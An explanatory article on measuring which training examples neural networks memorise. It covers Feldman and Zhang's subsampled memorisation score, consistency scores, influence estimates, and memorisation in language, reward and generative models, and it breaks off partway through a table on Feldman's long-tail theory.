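# Memorisation scores and the variance of gradients: measuring which training examples a neural network learns, and how

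## What it means for a network to learn or memorise an example

Researchers can compute a memorisation score and a variance of gradients (VoG) for each example in a neural network's training data. The memorisation score is high when the network gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. VoG is high when the network's sensitivity to the details of the example keeps changing during training. Both are example difficulty scores, which rank the examples in a dataset by how hard they are to learn. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use such rankings to reduce the computation needed for training by discarding easy examples, or to look for wrong labels and outliers.

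### Training a classifier

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. For example, a dataset might have ten labels and 500 photographs labelled "bird". Of these, 490 are ordinary side views of a small bird on a branch or a lawn. Nine are unusual, including a gull seen from directly below, a penguin under water, and a dark speck that might be a swallow or a distant aeroplane. The remaining photograph clearly shows an aeroplane, which somebody labelled "bird" by mistake.

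The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the recorded label falls. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 on one of the bird photographs, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss uses the recorded label even when it is wrong, so training on the misfiled aeroplane pushes the network towards "bird".

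Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. An epoch is one pass through all the data, and Kwok and colleagues train their networks for 160 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment of training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see how the network processed the gull at epoch 5 and at epoch 100.

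A classifier is meant to label new photographs correctly, so the people who train it hold some pictures back. The share of those that the network gets wrong is the test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the textbook terms. The true risk is the probability of an error on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can count it directly, so the test error serves as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the difference between the true risk and the training error, which can be counted. These are all averages, so a network with a test error of 2% might make scattered mistakes or fail on every gull seen from below.

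### Two gradients

The word "gradient" has two meanings in this literature, and the scores that rest on them have similar names. Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss on a photograph with pixels $x$ and recorded label $y$, when the network has weights $\theta$. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and everything else stays put. Training follows its negative,

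$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and, in practice, the gradient is an average over the batch.

The input gradient, $\nabla_x f_y(x;\theta)$, measures how the network's score for the label $y$ changes when the picture $x$ changes and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Here $f_y$ is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Displayed as an image, it shows where slight brightening or darkening would change the score for "bird" the most. Ordinary training does not use it, since the pixels never change.

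The parameter gradient and the input gradient can behave differently for the same photograph. Once the network gives the gull a probability of "bird" close to 1, the loss can hardly fall any further and the parameter gradient is close to zero. The input gradient of the raw score need not shrink, and it may still change from one checkpoint to the next, for instance if the score first depends on the blue of the sky and later on the outline of the wings. GraNd, one of the scores that Kwok and colleagues compare, is the size of the parameter gradient, while VoG tracks the input gradient through training.

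### The random-label experiment

Much of the interest in what networks do with single examples comes from an experiment on whole datasets. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced each training image's label with a random one. The images no longer predicted the labels, so nothing a network could learn from them would help it classify new images. The team trained several common networks on the relabelled data, then did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

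| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

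Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the test results with random labels are as expected. The training results are surprising because the networks fitted random labels almost as well as true ones. The training settings were the same, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted pure noise in place of the photographs, and began to converge sooner than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart from each other than photographs of the same kind of object are.

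For the rows above, the team had switched off the usual regularisers, which restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely. With two of them, dropout and weight decay, switched on, Inception V3 still reached 91.18% training accuracy on the random ImageNet labels. The exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels under weight decay.

Size alone makes such a fit possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any values to $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images they used, that is roughly 102,000 weights, and the small Inception has 1.6 million. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to establish that ordinary training finds them.

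A training accuracy of 100% is no evidence that a network has found anything general, since networks can also reach it on random labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this result rules out an earlier explanation of good test results. On that explanation, a network may be able to express almost any function in principle, but perhaps training only ever reaches fairly simple ones, for which a low training error is a sound sign of a low true risk. If that were so, networks trained on labels without a pattern would have had a high training error, and they did not.

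The partial-corruption version of the experiment is the closest to the bird class. Each label had probability $p$ of being replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of $p$, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. So a single network fitted both labels that follow from features shared by thousands of pictures and labels that it could only have fitted one by one, and its perfect training score did not distinguish between them. The test error measures the overall damage but does not identify any particular picture, and a single misfiled aeroplane among 500 birds would barely change it.

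I take the experiment's reach to be limited in one respect.

Experiments with random labels show what a network can memorise, but not how much of an ordinary dataset it does memorise. Finding that out requires a measurement on each example.

### Label memorisation and word-for-word reproduction

If the rest of the dataset gives no clue to an example's label, a network can fit that label only by memorising it, as Feldman and Zhang (2020) observe in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measure memorisation by how much more likely a network is to label an example correctly when its training set includes that example than when it doesn't. An ordinary bird on a branch scores near zero, because the network can learn the same thing from 489 others like it. The aeroplane misfiled as a bird should score near one, because networks trained on it will answer "bird", while networks that never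 saw it will mostly answer "aeroplane", which counts as wrong against the recorded label. The gull seen from below could score anywhere in between, depending on whether other pictures in the set resemble it.

In this sense, the network memorises a link between a picture and a label. It need not be able to redraw the picture. In work on language models, however, "memorisation" usually means that the model can reproduce its training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a common test, which gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. Another survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), groups label memorisation with the definitions used to study generalisation, separately from those used in security.

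Repetition has opposite effects on the two kinds of memorisation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the with-and-without comparison to text. They trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and measured how much better the models predicted each document when it was in their quarter. Among some 38,000 news articles with at least one near-copy in the data, the score fell as the number of near-copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). The definition implies this, since a model that misses one copy still trains on the others. Word-for-word reproduction, by contrast, becomes more likely with repetition. The texts that language models reproduce are therefore "neither long-tail nor noisy" (*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2024), whereas one expects label memorisation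 in rare and noisy examples.

Recent work on reproduction has nonetheless begun to use a comparison, because a model may complete a sentence exactly just because the sentence is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. With continuations of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, which it could not have memorised, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be predictability. At fifty tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. This test's baseline is the same model's results on other text, whereas a memorisation score's baseline is other models' results on the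 same example.

### Three ways of being hard

People call the gull, the speck and the misfiled aeroplane "hard", although the three have little in common. The gull is atypical, meaning that it is rare but correctly labelled. The speck is ambiguous because the picture is not enough to determine which label is right, and the aeroplane is mislabelled.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use probability to distinguish mislabelled examples, atypical examples and outliers. A mislabelled example is an ordinary input with the wrong label, so the distribution of inputs is unchanged and only the relation of label to input differs. An atypical example has the correct label, and its input has a small but positive probability. An outlier is an input that the source of the data would never produce, such as a photograph of a dog in a set of handwritten digits. These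 definitions clearly separate improbable inputs from impossible ones, but someone with only 500 photographs and no access to their source has to use judgement to tell them apart.

That scheme has no separate category for ambiguous examples, and researchers tend to define them by what happens in training. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) selects handwritten digits as ambiguous if the network's confidence averages between 0.3 and 0.7 and has a high standard deviation, above 0.125 for the MNIST digits. This method is practical, but a clear picture of a rare kind could meet both conditions while the network is still learning it.

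The differences matter because the remedies conflict. A wrong label needs correcting, and an outlier may be worth removing. An atypical example is valid, and Seedat and colleagues suggest that it may be worth collecting more like it. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) similarly distinguishes noisy examples, where the uncertainty is in the data themselves, from atypical ones, where the uncertainty comes from having too little data and would fall with more. Deleting the hardest tenth of the bird class to remove errors may also remove the gull and the penguin.

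Of the 18 scoring methods that Seedat and colleagues reviewed, none had been published with a quantitative test on atypical examples. The original evaluation of variance of gradients (VoG), for example, measured how well the score detected mildly shifted inputs, but relied on visual inspection of the images for rare examples.

### What each measure needs

The scores also differ in what they are computed from, which determines how much computation they need and what question they can answer. Memorisation scores need many trained networks, some trained with the example and some without. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. The consistency score, or C-score, which is the probability that networks trained without an example still label it correctly, also needs many trained networks.

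VoG uses checkpoints from the training history of one network. Counting forgetting events, the moments when an example that the network had classified correctly becomes misclassified, also requires the history of one network. Training produces this history anyway, and keeping it takes few extra resources. But the history contains no run without the example, so any evidence VoG gives about memorisation is indirect.

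Other measures need only one fully trained network. Input loss curvature, for instance, measures how sharply the loss curves when the input changes slightly. Loss and accuracy are of little use at that stage, because a large network has fitted nearly every example and the scores barely differ between them. GraNd and EL2N also need only one checkpoint, but it has to come from early in training, before the differences between examples have vanished. EL2N takes less compute than GraNd and measures the size of the network's error on an example. Kwok and colleagues use the checkpoint from epoch 20.

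Each of these numbers depends on more than the photograph. Kwok and colleagues stress that an example's difficulty depends on the rest of the training data, the type of network and the training method. If two hundred pictures of gulls from below were added to the bird class, the unusual gull picture would become an ordinary one, even though the image itself hadn't changed.

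## How a memorisation score is defined and estimated

Vitaly Feldman defined the memorisation score in a 2019 theoretical paper. The score compares networks trained on a whole dataset with networks trained on the same dataset without one example. Calculating this for each of 50,000 photographs would take too much computing time, so Feldman and Zhang estimate a closely related score using networks each trained on a random 70% of the data.

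### The leave-one-out definition

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples, let $(x_i, y_i)$ be one photograph with its recorded label, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the whole training procedure, including the type of network and the number of epochs. Chance enters the procedure through the starting weights and the order of the batches, so two runs on the same data produce two different networks. Write $S^{\setminus i}$ for the dataset without example $i$, and $P_i(\mathcal{A}, D)$ for the probability that running $\mathcal{A}$ on a dataset $D$ produces a network that gives photograph $i$ its recorded label. Feldman's score is

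$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = P_i(\mathcal{A}, S) - P_i(\mathcal{A}, S^{\setminus i}).$$ A score of 0 means that including the example makes no difference to the network's answer on it, and a score of 1 means that it makes all the difference.

Both terms are probabilities, and the only way to estimate them is to train networks and count how often they label the example correctly. If the true probability is $q$, the fraction measured over $k$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Reducing it to $\sigma$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. One set of runs on the full dataset gives the first term for every example. The second term needs a new set for each example, because networks trained without one example are still trained on the others. For a dataset of $n$ examples, this takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs in total.

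CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the worst case is 25 runs per image, or 1.25 million runs in total. At the speeds that Feldman and Zhang report, one run of their main network, ResNet50, takes about four hours on a single graphics processor, so all the runs would take about 570 years on that processor. An error of 0.1 is also large enough that a score of 0.2 would often be confused with one of 0.3.

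### Leaving out 30% at a time

Feldman and Zhang's algorithm gets every score from one shared pool of networks.

1. Choose a subset size $m$ and a number of trials $t$, and draw $t$ random subsets $I_1, \dots, I_t$ of $m$ examples each. Feldman and Zhang take $m = 0.7n$, with $t = 2{,}000$ for ImageNet and $t = 4{,}000$ for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.
2. Train one network from scratch on each subset, using the same procedure every time. Call the networks $h_1, \dots, h_t$.
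3. For each training example $i$, divide the networks into those whose subset included $i$ and those whose subset did not. With 2,000 networks the groups have about 1,400 and 600 members.
4. Find the share of each group that gives $x_i$ its recorded label, and subtract:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}_m(i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k].$$

5. Keep the same division of the networks, but check their answers on a test photograph instead of on $x_i$. The difference is the influence of example $i$ on that test photograph. Do this for every pair of a training and a test example.

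The third step reduces the number of networks that must be trained. A network whose subset includes the gull and omits the penguin counts towards the gull's first term and the penguin's second. Each network counts towards one of the two terms for every example in the dataset, so the number of networks no longer grows with the number of examples.

Putting 70% of the data in each subset is a compromise. Larger subsets bring the score closer to Feldman's original, in which only one example is missing. But each example also has to be missing from many subsets. If each subset held 99% of the data, only about 40 of 4,000 networks would be trained without a given photograph.

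The method still takes a lot of computation. By the same reported speeds, training 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 takes about 16,000 processor-hours. Each of the 2,000 ImageNet runs takes around 50 hours on a machine with eight processors. To limit the computation, Feldman and Zhang used networks that were less accurate than the best of the time. When trained on all the data, theirs reached about 73% on ImageNet and 76% on CIFAR-100. They also published the scores for both datasets, so other researchers can use them without training any networks.

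### How large the error is

Write $p$ for the smaller of $m/n$ and $1 - m/n$, which is 0.3 here. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

The first two parts of the bound come from estimating two proportions, each from its own group of networks. The last part covers the case in which the random draw puts far fewer networks than expected into one of the groups. The size of the dataset does not appear in the bound. For ImageNet, with $t = 2{,}000$, the sum is $1/600 + 1/1{,}400$ plus a negligible remainder, or about 0.0024. The square root is 0.049, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.05. With 4,000 networks it is at most about 0.035.

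The real error is smaller, partly because Feldman and Zhang use all of the networks for both terms. The proof uses half of them for each term, with the second half trained on subsets of $m - 1$ examples, so that the number of other examples is the same with and without the photograph. One extra example makes no practical difference, so Feldman and Zhang train every network on $m$ examples. The error is also smaller because most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where counts vary little. If 10% of the 600 networks trained without the gull label it correctly, that share has a standard deviation of only about 0.012.

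The bound concerns the subsampled score, which can differ a good deal from the leave-one-out score when a photograph has a near-copy in the dataset. Suppose the dataset has two almost identical pictures of the gull, and a network labels both correctly 99% of the time if it has trained on either one, and 10% of the time if it has trained on neither. Under Feldman's leave-one-out definition, each picture scores 0, because removing one leaves the other. With 70% subsets, the networks trained without the first picture still had the second about 70% of the time, so they label the first correctly with probability $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.10 \approx 0.72$, and its score is 0.27. With 25% subsets, the score would be 0.67. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as the leave-one-out values. That seems fair for a photograph without lookalikes, but if a photograph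 has them, its score depends on the subset size.

### Three photographs and their scores

The bird class from earlier can supply some invented values.

| Photograph | Correct when trained on | Correct when left out | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird on a branch | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gull seen from directly below | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Aeroplane labelled "bird" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

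The gull scores high because networks trained without it fail to recognise it. The aeroplane scores high because its label is wrong, and networks trained without it recognise it as an aeroplane. Their scores of 0.89 and 0.96 don't distinguish the two cases, since a slightly stranger gull would also have scored 0.96. Among real images with scores close to 1, Feldman and Zhang found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

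A low score can also arise in two ways, because the score is the difference between two terms and doesn't show how large either one is. An example that networks get right 98% of the time, with or without training on it, scores about the same as one they never get right. Large image classifiers fit nearly everything they train on, so the second case is rare among photographs, but it is common in text.

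### The consistency score

Since the first term is close to 1 for almost every photograph, most of the information is in the second. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, built a separate measure on the second term alone. They ask how likely a network is to label an example correctly without having trained on it, as the amount of other training data grows. For training sets $D$ of $n$ examples, drawn from the source of the data $\mathcal{P}$, this consistency profile is

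$$C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mathcal{P}^n}\big[\Pr(f(x; D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y)\big],$$

where $f(x; D)$ is the answer of a network trained on $D$. The C-score is the average of the profile over different values of $n$. High means easy, so it runs in the opposite direction to the memorisation score.

A direct calculation for CIFAR-10, with a thousand runs for every image and every possible subset size, would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead used Feldman and Zhang's pooling method and trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. Even that required too much computation for ImageNet, so they used 2,000 networks at 70% only.

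They average over sizes because any single size bunches the examples together. With little data, the hard examples all score near the bottom, and with a lot of data, most of the others score near the top. The single size that best reproduces the averaged ranking is 10% of the data for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100. They chose 70% for ImageNet, which continues this pattern, but they had no averaged ranking to check it against.

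The consistency profile at a given subset size is the second term of the subsampled memorisation score. For an example that the network fits, the memorisation score is therefore about one minus the consistency. For the table above, this approximation gives 0.02, 0.90 and 0.99, while the actual scores are 0.01, 0.89 and 0.96.

The full profile contains more information than either number. An image of an ordinary bird reaches high consistency even when the subsets are small. Examples at the bottom of the ranking stay low even with 90% of the data, sometimes below chance. Jiang and colleagues observe that extra data can lower consistency for ambiguous examples, because the better a network learns the general rule, the more firmly it applies that rule to the exception. They compare this with children who start to say "goed" as they hear more English.

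### Influence, and what one example is worth

A memorisation score is the influence of an example on itself. In the language-model study by Zhang and colleagues, one training article had a memorisation score of 0.378. The held-out data contained the same text under a slightly different web address, and the influence of the training copy on the held-out copy was also 0.378.

Near-copies within the training data are harder to spot from the score alone. With 70% subsets, each of the two gull pictures has an influence of 0.27 on itself and 0.27 on the other, so a list of self-influences would show only two middling scores. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) argues for examining the influence of all training examples on a given target. In its experiments on language models, records with near-duplicates were on average five times easier to extract from the model, and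 self-influence understated this risk. In CIFAR-10, the full distribution of influences revealed the near-duplicates.

Feldman and Zhang also offer a justification from game theory, where the Shapley value is an established way to divide the credit for a joint result among the players. Here the players are training examples and the result, $U(S)$, is the expected accuracy on some chosen photograph after training on $S$. They remark that with subsets of half the data, their influence estimate is closely related to the Shapley value. The remark seems to have the wrong name in it. They describe the Shapley value as the average gain from adding an example to a uniformly random subset of the others. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, give that definition to a different quantity, the Banzhaf value:

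$$\phi_{\text{Banzhaf}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \big[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\big],$$

$$\phi_{\text{Shapley}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus i \\ |S| = k-1}} \big[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Nearly all subsets of 50,000 examples have close to 25,000 members, so drawing subsets of exactly half the data gives almost the same result. The Shapley value gives every subset *size* the same weight, so what an example adds to a set of 500 counts as much as what it adds to a set of 25,000. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value is more robust to noise in $U$ than any other value in its family, which includes the Shapley and leave-one-out values. It is also the only one in the family that can be estimated from a single pool of trained networks by sorting them,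 for each example, into those trained with it and those trained without it.

Their experiment shows how bad the noise can be. They took 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, and measured how much each contributed to a network's accuracy on held-out data, in five repetitions that differed only in the random seed. The correlation between the resulting rankings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. Memorisation scores are easier to estimate than these values, because training on one photograph barely changes a network's overall accuracy but can completely change its answer on that photograph. Even so, a leave-one-out comparison based on one or two runs is probably worthless.

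### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation by retraining only the last layer of the network. In an image classifier, this layer turns a list of a few thousand numbers, called the image's representation, into a score for each label. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, stored its representation of every image, and then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on 70% of the stored representations. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks.

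Training only the last layer failed to find the memorised examples. Only 38 training images scored above 0.25, the level that Feldman and Zhang treat as significant, compared with 18,099 under full training, more than a third of the dataset. Lack of capacity is an unlikely reason, because the last layer has over 200,000 weights for 50,000 images. The influence estimates were also worse, and most of the strongly linked pairs had no visual similarity.

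The likely explanation is that the shared representation came from a network trained on every image, including those left out when training each new last layer. That training would have moved the network's representation of the odd gull close to those of other birds, so any reasonably accurate last layer would classify it as a bird. The accuracies fit this explanation. The new last layers, trained on 70% of the images, averaged 75.8% on the test set, almost matching the 75.9% of the network that supplied the representation. Whole networks trained on 70% of the images reached only 72.3%.

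Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation takes place in the representation, before the last layer. That is a reasonable reading for a network trained in the usual way. The experiment does not show which of the dozens of earlier layers are involved, or how much a last layer would memorise if the representation came from a network trained without the image. In practice, measuring what a network does without an example requires training every part that learns without it. Later researchers looking for substitutes that take less computation mostly abandoned retraining and used records from a single training run.

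### Language models

To apply the score to text, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens, rather than whether it predicts the right label. A document's counterfactual memorisation is the average share for the models trained on it, about 100 of the 400, minus the average for the other 300 or so.

To test whether 400 models were enough, they split the models into separate groups, ranked the documents by each group's scores, and compared the rankings. Rankings from groups of six models were unstable. With 96 models per group, the correlation between rankings was already levelling off near 1, and with 192 the rankings were nearly stable. A stable ranking is a weaker requirement than precise scores, because the order can settle while individual scores still contain some error.

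The scores are distributed differently from those of photographs. On the news dataset, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training documents and 31.1% in held-out ones, so no document comes near a score of 1. A press announcement written entirely in capital letters had one of the highest scores, 0.65. Templated stock-market notices, which exist in many near-identical copies, scored about 0.04. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in a foreign language, also scored low, because even models trained on them could not predict them. Documents of intermediate difficulty scored highest. Using low scores to select easy texts would therefore also select some of the worst ones.

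These models had about 112 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a large commercial model. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a counterfactual test needs the training data and the means to retrain, while a reproduction test needs only the finished model and the text in question. Researchers have found a few ways around this obstacle. *TRAP* (2026) uses just two models, trained on complementary halves of the data. The difference between them is an unbiased but noisy estimate of counterfactual memorisation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses difference-in-differences, an econometric design that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. It finds that in Pythia, a family of language models in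 graded sizes, memorisation is stronger and more persistent in the larger models.

A small pool of models can still be used to study memorisation across groups of examples. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which learn from human judgements to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They trained 25 models, with each pair of replies in the training data of 20 and absent from that of the other five. Because the second term is estimated from only five models, its standard deviation could be as high as 0.22, so a single pair's score is unreliable. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable, and unexpectedly they showed that the models memorised pairs for which the user had a *strong* preference. Models predicted these preferences well after training on the pairs, but on unseen pairs, strong preferences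 were little easier to predict than weak ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would use general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for the controversial ones. They report both terms alongside the difference, which distinguishes pairs the models always get right from pairs they always get wrong.

### Models that generate images

Because a generative model has no label to predict, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, use the probability that the model assigns to the image itself. The score is the logarithm of that probability when the image is in the training data minus the logarithm when it is left out. A score of 10 means that training on the image made it about 22,000 times more probable. To estimate the score, they divide the data into ten parts, train ten models that each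 miss one part, and repeat this ten times with new divisions, so 90 models train on each image and ten do not.

For one common type of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring images looked odd, but others looked no different from images with low scores. The scale has no natural threshold, and van den Burg and Williams warn against comparing values between datasets. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. It scores an image by how much less likely the model would be to generate it if it had been left out of the training data.

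*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses "memorize" to describe the images that a model generates. Its title appears to contradict the results on classifiers, where typical images score near zero, but the conflict may arise only because reproduction differs from counterfactual memorisation.

### A property of the procedure and the dataset

The training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and the dataset $S$ both appear in Feldman's formula, and researchers have measured how much the scores depend on each.

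Feldman and Zhang measured the effect of the network's architecture on CIFAR-100. They computed scores from 2,000 networks of each of four types (ResNet50, ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100), with a second, independent set of ResNet50s for comparison. They measured agreement between two sets of networks as the number of examples that scored above a given threshold in both, divided by the number that scored above it in at least one. The two sets of ResNet50s agreed closely on which examples were memorised. Agreement between types was also high, and decreased roughly as the difference in their accuracy grew, as expected, since a more accurate network correctly classifies more of the examples left out of its training set. Influence estimates were less consistent. In two repetitions with ResNet50, about 82% of the pairs selected in one also appeared in the other, even though the threshold was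 chosen partly to keep that figure high.

Jiang and colleagues found similar agreement for the C-score on CIFAR-10, where rankings from Inception correlated above 0.91 with those from three other networks. All the networks in both comparisons are convolutional, which means they process an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this shared design may explain the agreement, and they leave newer designs without convolution for later work.

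Scores also depend on the length of training and on the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ of the weight updates. In the language models of Zhang and colleagues, total memorisation grew with every additional epoch, and the scores of about 59% of the news articles rose throughout. When van den Burg and Williams cut the learning rate to a tenth for a model of handwritten digits, the highest score fell from about 210 to about 80. The model still memorised at the lower rate, even though there was no visible gap between training and test loss, which people often take as a sign that a model has not memorised anything. The highest-scoring digit was a far outlier when it was left out of the training data, but about as probable as an average digit of its class when it was included.

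*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) varied the number of classes in the training data. The average memorisation score and the share of examples scoring above 0.25 (a threshold the paper calls rather arbitrary) both rose with the number of classes. One plausible reason is that each new class adds another wrong answer that a network can give for a photograph it has not trained on.

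## Why networks memorise rare examples, and what removing them costs

More than a third of the training images in CIFAR-100 have memorisation scores above 0.25. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposes that memorising odd examples makes a network more accurate on new examples. In textbook learning theory, memorisation is a fault, because fitting one odd or mislabelled picture makes the network's function more complicated and seems to help with nothing else. A well-tuned training procedure should therefore leave that picture misclassified. Some theorists have shown that fitting every label can be harmless, but Feldman points out that procedures that leave some labels unfitted do just as well on the problems those theorists studied. Harmlessness therefore can't explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly everything.

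### Subpopulations that appear once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which need not match any category that a person would name. Bird photographs, for example, differ by species, angle and background, and a few combinations are common while many are rare. The standard model of such a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$.

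A training set of $n$ pictures from such a mixture contains exactly one picture from each of many subpopulations. The value of learning one of these singletons depends on how often its subpopulation will come up again. If gulls seen from below make up about $1/n$ of all pictures, learning the label of the single gull improves accuracy on that $1/n$ of future pictures. If a singleton's subpopulation is so rare that it will practically never recur, its label is useless. Feldman calls the gull atypical and the second kind of singleton an outlier. He uses "outlier" to mean extremely rare, whereas Seedat and colleagues use it to mean impossible.

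The two cases look the same in the training set because it contains only one picture of each. To guarantee that it fits the useful labels, a training procedure therefore has to fit the useless ones as well.

### The cost of leaving a singleton unfitted

Feldman's basic model replaces each subpopulation with a single point that has one frequency and one correct label. There are $N$ points. Chance picks the frequency of each from a list $\pi$, the prior, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The labels come from a separate random choice, $\mathcal{F}$. For every learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, Feldman proves that

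$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,\mathcal{F},\mathcal{A}) \ge \mathrm{opt}(\pi,\mathcal{F}) + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{errn}_S(\mathcal{A},1)\big].$$

The left side is the algorithm's expected error on new examples, averaged over the random frequencies, labels and training sets. The term $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach. It is above zero, because even the best algorithm has to guess the labels of subpopulations that are missing from the training set. The count $\mathrm{errn}_S(\mathcal{A},1)$ is the number of singletons in the training set $S$ that the trained classifier gets wrong, and $\tau_1$ is the cost of each one:

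$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The formula averages $\alpha$ weighted by this probability, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once. In this model, a classifier that misclassifies the singleton also misclassifies the rest of its subpopulation, which adds the subpopulation's frequency to the error.

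Feldman uses a prior with just two frequencies, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, which makes the calculation easy. With $n = 1{,}000$ training pictures, the approximate values are:

| | Atypical | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all pictures | 50% | 50% |
| Subpopulations that appear once | 184 | 500 |
| Subpopulations that appear twice | 92 | 0.25 |

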